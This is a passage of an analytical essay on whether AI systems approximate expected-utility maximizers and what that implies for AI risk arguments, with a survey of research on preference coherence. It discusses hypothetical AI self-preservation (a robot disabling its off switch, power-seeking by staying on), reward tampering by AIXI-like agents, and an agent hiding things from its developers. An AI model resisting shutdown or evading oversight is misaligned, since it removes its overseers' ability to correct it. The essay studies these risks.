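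AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards consistent preferences, but nobody knows how strong it is. A possible loss changes a system only if the system or its developers notice the inconsistency, consider the loss large enough to bother with, and can change the preferences. Inconsistencies that cause only small losses may therefore last, just as competition is unlikely to ruin a firm that earns 0.08% less profit than it could.

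This weakens the first two steps but doesn't refute them, because the argument requires only that systems come close to maximizing expected utility. A system could do so by earning nearly the best possible payoff, nearly satisfying the axioms, or usually making the same choice as a maximizer.

### A nearly optimal payoff

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a point for each order it packs, and can pack 1,000 orders in a year. There is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off during the year, on average halfway through, so it loses an average of 5 points. It could disable its off switch in the time it takes to pack one order. An exact maximizer would do this, because it would then expect 999 points instead of 995. But a robot that only comes within 1% of the best possible score might leave the switch alone.

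A robot with a 50% chance of being switched off loses 250 points on average, so it has to disable the switch to get within 1% of the best possible score. The theory's predictions therefore hold for a nearly optimal system when acting differently would cause a large loss, as they did for the worker who would lose $3,000 in health benefits by earning another dollar. When the loss would be small, the system can do almost anything, because choices near the best one score almost as well.

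However, developers usually know only how well a system performs on average. Suppose one robot in a thousand faces the 50% chance of being switched off, and the others face none. A design that never touches the switch loses only about 0.25 points per robot on average, or 0.025% of the best score. So a nearly perfect average score is weak evidence of what a system will do in rare situations, and opportunities to disable an off switch are probably rare in training.

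### Nearly satisfied axioms

Chambers and Echenique's theorem shows that preferences that nearly satisfy the expected-utility axioms are close to the preferences of some expected-utility maximizer. But the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes the maximizer values, and without such a restriction even an exact maximizer could do anything.

Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but perhaps it likes bananas best at the first swap, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third, and so gets what it wants each time. We can explain any behaviour this way by supposing that the agent values doing exactly what it does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the argument. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes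 a utility function that assigns high utility to those twitches, and it has no use for resources.

The theory therefore predicts nothing about resources or off switches unless the utility function is restricted. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …* suggests that people who call a system an approximate utility maximizer have in mind preferences that stay the same over time and don't change with tiny changes in circumstances. This restriction excludes the fruit trader but not a robot that always wants to twitch.

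Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that systems are unlikely to end up with such strange goals. Suppose a system values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, and trades inconsistently within that range. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This is also a continuity claim, since it assumes that the system's new preferences will be close to its old ones. It seems plausible that a system that already cares about something in the world will pursue it with less waste once it becomes consistent. But this doesn't explain why a system would care about anything in the world.

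People argued about this gap again in 2026, when a defender of the original argument said that training fills it. Developers grade AI systems on their results, so training removes behaviour that goes around in circles, much as evolution has in animals. A critic replied that this adds the premise that the system will care almost only about results. He imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about the play money and only want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers, so they would leave obvious profits untouched. Someone else answered that such traders would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent ones. The critic accepted this for markets, but said that whether AI systems care only about results was the point in dispute.

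The critic is right about the logic, and nobody in the exchange claimed that the mathematics alone shows that AI is dangerous. But the premise about training is reasonable for systems that developers reward for completing long tasks. It most strongly supports predictions about situations similar to training.

A system that cares about results might still fall short of maximizing in a way that matters. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but if both are utility maximizers, they will still fight over the energy needed to make the cubes. A system without fully coherent preferences can tend to bring about an outcome without wanting everything that might help bring it about. For example, a system that paints whatever its owner brings it makes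 many things red without trying to take over the paint factory.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) more directly disputes the link between avoiding waste and maximizing expected utility. The theorems people cite for this link mostly show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. They don't show that an agent that violates those axioms will suffer avoidable losses. Thornley thinks an agent can violate the axiom of completeness, which requires it to rank any two options or be indifferent between them, without suffering such losses.

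One of Thornley's examples involves a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Maya can't say which she would rather have, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help her decide. He calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would settle the choice. She might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would leave her a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

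*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* quotes Yudkowsky's reply, which asked for an example of something such an agent would do that is "incoherent yet not dominated". Maya's choices could serve as one. In one situation she takes the album rather than the egg plus a dollar, and in another she takes the egg rather than the album plus a dollar. No single utility function fits both choices, but neither goes against her preferences.

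But suppose a coin toss will decide which of these choices she faces. With her current habits, she has an equal chance of getting the album or the egg. If she plans to take the dollar either way, she keeps those chances and also gets a dollar. So if Maya thinks far enough ahead, she has a reason to decide how much the album is worth to her relative to the egg. Thornley is right that the theorems don't force her to, but gaps in her preferences may still leave her worse off.

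How much this matters for prediction depends on how large the gap is and which choices it affects. If a few dollars would always settle Maya's choice, an economist who treats her as a maximizer will rarely be wrong. But a gap could also affect the choice that people most want to predict. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have a gap between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they won't give up anything to influence when they are shut down. Such a system could behave like a maximizer in nearly all its other choices.

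### The same choice most of the time

Suppose an AI agent makes the same choice as an exact maximizer 99% of the time, and its deviations are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without deviating is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Over 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without deviating, the agent can deviate on average only about once in 950 choices.

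A deviation may not matter, however. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn can find another route, so a prediction that the parcel will arrive can be right even if the robot takes many wrong turns, although a prediction of its exact route would be wrong. By contrast, an agent that is trying to hide something from its developers might fail because of a single slip, in which case the theory of exact maximizers would overestimate how often it succeeds. As with the building and the fish pond, the length of the task matters, and so does whether later steps correct an earlier error or make it worse.

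The deviations may also not be independent. An agent could match the maximizer in every choice about packing orders and differ in every choice about its off switch. If one choice in a hundred concerns the switch, the agent still agrees with the maximizer 99% of the time.

### The case for studying ideal agents

Researchers who study exact maximizers know that nobody can build one. In AI alignment, some of them defend "unbounded analysis", which means first working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Their favourite example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching through every possible game. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for the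 computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But someone who, like Poe, couldn't solve the problem even with unlimited computing power would hardly have known where to start.

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) make a similar case for using ideal agents to find safety problems early. Their main example is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. It considers every computable way the universe might work, gives simpler possibilities more weight, updates these weights as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the original AIXI, so they rely on results that also hold for finite versions.

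In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several agents of this kind would take control of the input that supplies their reward, much like the laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains and stopped eating. The following year, Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid this if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and its utility function is defined on its own model of that environment rather than on a reward signal.

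Studying ideal agents is a good way to find problems worth checking for, and sometimes to find a solution before anyone builds a dangerous system. It is less useful for predicting what a particular system will do. Shannon's analysis explained why a machine could play chess but not which moves Deep Blue would choose. A rough approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man, but it is presumably too limited to work out that it could tamper with its own score. An approximation may show no sign of an ideal agent's strategy until it is capable enough to discover that strategy, so an early version's good behaviour isn't strong evidence about later ones.

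### Predicting an exact maximizer in a new situation

Even if a system were an exact maximizer, its past behaviour might not show what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can learn from watching such a system. They assume that the system has a model of its environment that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, and that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize.

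In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments so that as many patients as possible recover. A patient's blood pressure, which can be at one of two levels, affects the result. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. During training, two of the five kinds have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for both of these, and treatment 0 works for only one. Each treatment works for one of the other three kinds.

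The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. The drug changes nothing for the two kinds of patient already at that level. But nobody has seen what happens to the other three kinds at level 1, so the system's model could predict anything for them. Bellot and colleagues describe two models the system might have learned, which agree exactly on the training data.

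| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

A system with one model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the other would choose treatment 0. Before the drug was introduced, both would have chosen treatment 1 for patients as a whole. A system's estimate of the recovery rate under treatment 1 minus the rate under treatment 0 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

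An observer could predict the choice if more of the training patients had been at level 1. Suppose that 80% of them were, and that the treatments worked as well at that level as before. Treatment 1 would cure at least 80% of patients who take the drug, and treatment 0 would cure between 40% and 60% of them. An exact maximizer would have to choose treatment 1, because it would believe that treatment 1 is better by at least 0.2.

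Bellot and colleagues also consider a bounded agent, which reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some amount λ. In this example, the agent still has to choose treatment 1 if λ is 0.1, but might choose either treatment if λ is 0.3. For these treatments, an observer can be sure the agent will choose treatment 1 only if the share of training patients at level 1 exceeds (1 + λ)/1.5, which is 67% for an exact maximizer, 73% when λ is 0.1 and 87% when it is 0.3.

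Simon's principle holds here, since the required share approaches the exact maximizer's as λ approaches zero. The sensitivity is also low, at two thirds. In the original example, the difficulty comes almost entirely from the new situation and would remain if λ were zero. This suggests that anyone predicting an AI system's behaviour should worry at least as much about what it believes as about how well it maximizes.

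Other departures from the ideal widen the range of possible behaviour too. When Bellot and colleagues let the system's beliefs about training be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the range in the original example widened from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer has no idea how, past behaviour can't rule out either treatment. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range, as it does when a system infers a person's rewards.

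### Predictions that need less rationality

Some predictions about maximizers may hold for systems that are far from maximizing, just as demand curves slope down even when buyers choose at random. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in certain environments, optimal behaviour for most reward functions involves keeping options open and staying switched on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended this result to many ways of choosing that aren't optimal.

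A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a robot's future has ten possible outcomes, and in one of them someone switches it off immediately. Each outcome has a different score, and we consider every way of reassigning those scores among them.

- An exact maximizer lets itself be switched off only when that outcome has the highest score, which happens in a tenth of the reassignments.
- A satisficer that picks at random from the three best outcomes has "off" among its options in 30% of the reassignments and picks it a third of the time, which also makes a tenth.
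- A robot that always picks the worst outcome is switched off in a tenth of the reassignments too.

The result depends on symmetry rather than rationality. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. When more outcomes require staying on than being off, most ways of reassigning the goal lead a retargetable system to stay on.

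But the prediction follows from such weak assumptions that we learn little from it. A robot that picks the worst outcome stays on in nine cases out of ten, even though it is no good at achieving its goals. To predict that a system will outwit people who try to switch it off, we also have to assume that it is competent, so we again have to ask how close it is to a maximizer.

The result is also about most goals, counted in a particular way, but developers don't assign goals by shuffling scores. If they successfully train a robot to value being switched off when its owner asks, it doesn't matter that most other goals would have made it stay on. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that theorems of this kind don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. The theorems are more useful as a warning that a carelessly chosen goal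 could easily favour staying on.

### How consistent current models are

Researchers have started to measure how closely language models' choices fit a utility function. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues established the approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, for many pairs of outcomes, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models' preferences were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes showed a circular preference, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

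*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version of this method with 500 items. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers ask about only 12,500 of them, choosing later pairs in light of earlier answers. They suppose that an item's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√2)

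where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. If the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better item 76% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 92% of the time. The method therefore has noise built in, like the logit rule, and a good fit doesn't mean that the model always picks what it values most.

Utility functions often predict AI models' choices very well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The figure ranged from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and topic.

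At 94.4% accuracy, the fitted utilities still mispredict about one choice in 18. If the errors were independent, they would predict 12 choices in a row correctly only about half the time. More importantly, the test choices were of the same kind as those used for fitting. The researchers also tested whether the preferences affected the models' behavior, and their title describes the result as "a utility-behavior gap". A model can thus rank outcomes consistently when asked, without that ranking acting as an incentive in other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had found a stronger but still loose link. When their largest models made open-ended decisions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

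The three-step argument about AI requires systems whose actions serve consistent goals. Good answers to pairwise questions are only indirect evidence that a system acts this way.

Researchers also have to make sure that the answers reflect preferences, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests for this bias. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards either position, it should give each label a probability of one half.

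*Incoherent Values?* (2026) checks whether models respond sensibly to differences of degree. The researchers built 146 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ranked from lowest to highest. To make sure the rankings were clear, they had GPT-5.5 compare all 21 pairs on each ladder in both orders, and dropped any ladder on which it got fewer than 95% right. If another model fails on a remaining ladder, the question is therefore unlikely to be at fault. But this filter also removes the unclear cases in which even a strong model is inconsistent, so the test could make models look more coherent than they are.

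In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes on tasks instead of stated preferences, to see whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically. They ran models on the same task many times and split the error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of zero.

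Hägele and colleagues found that, on all the tasks they measured, models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself. These results support the worry about long tasks, in which an agent has many opportunities to deviate.

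A larger model can be more incoherent than a small one and still be closer to the ideal. Suppose a small model's squared error is 10, with 9 from bias and 1 from variance, and a larger model's is 2, with 1 from each. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 10% to 50%, but the larger model's total error is much smaller and its variance is the same. On a task with a known right answer, its payoff is closer to an exact maximizer's, even though a larger share of its remaining error is unpredictable.
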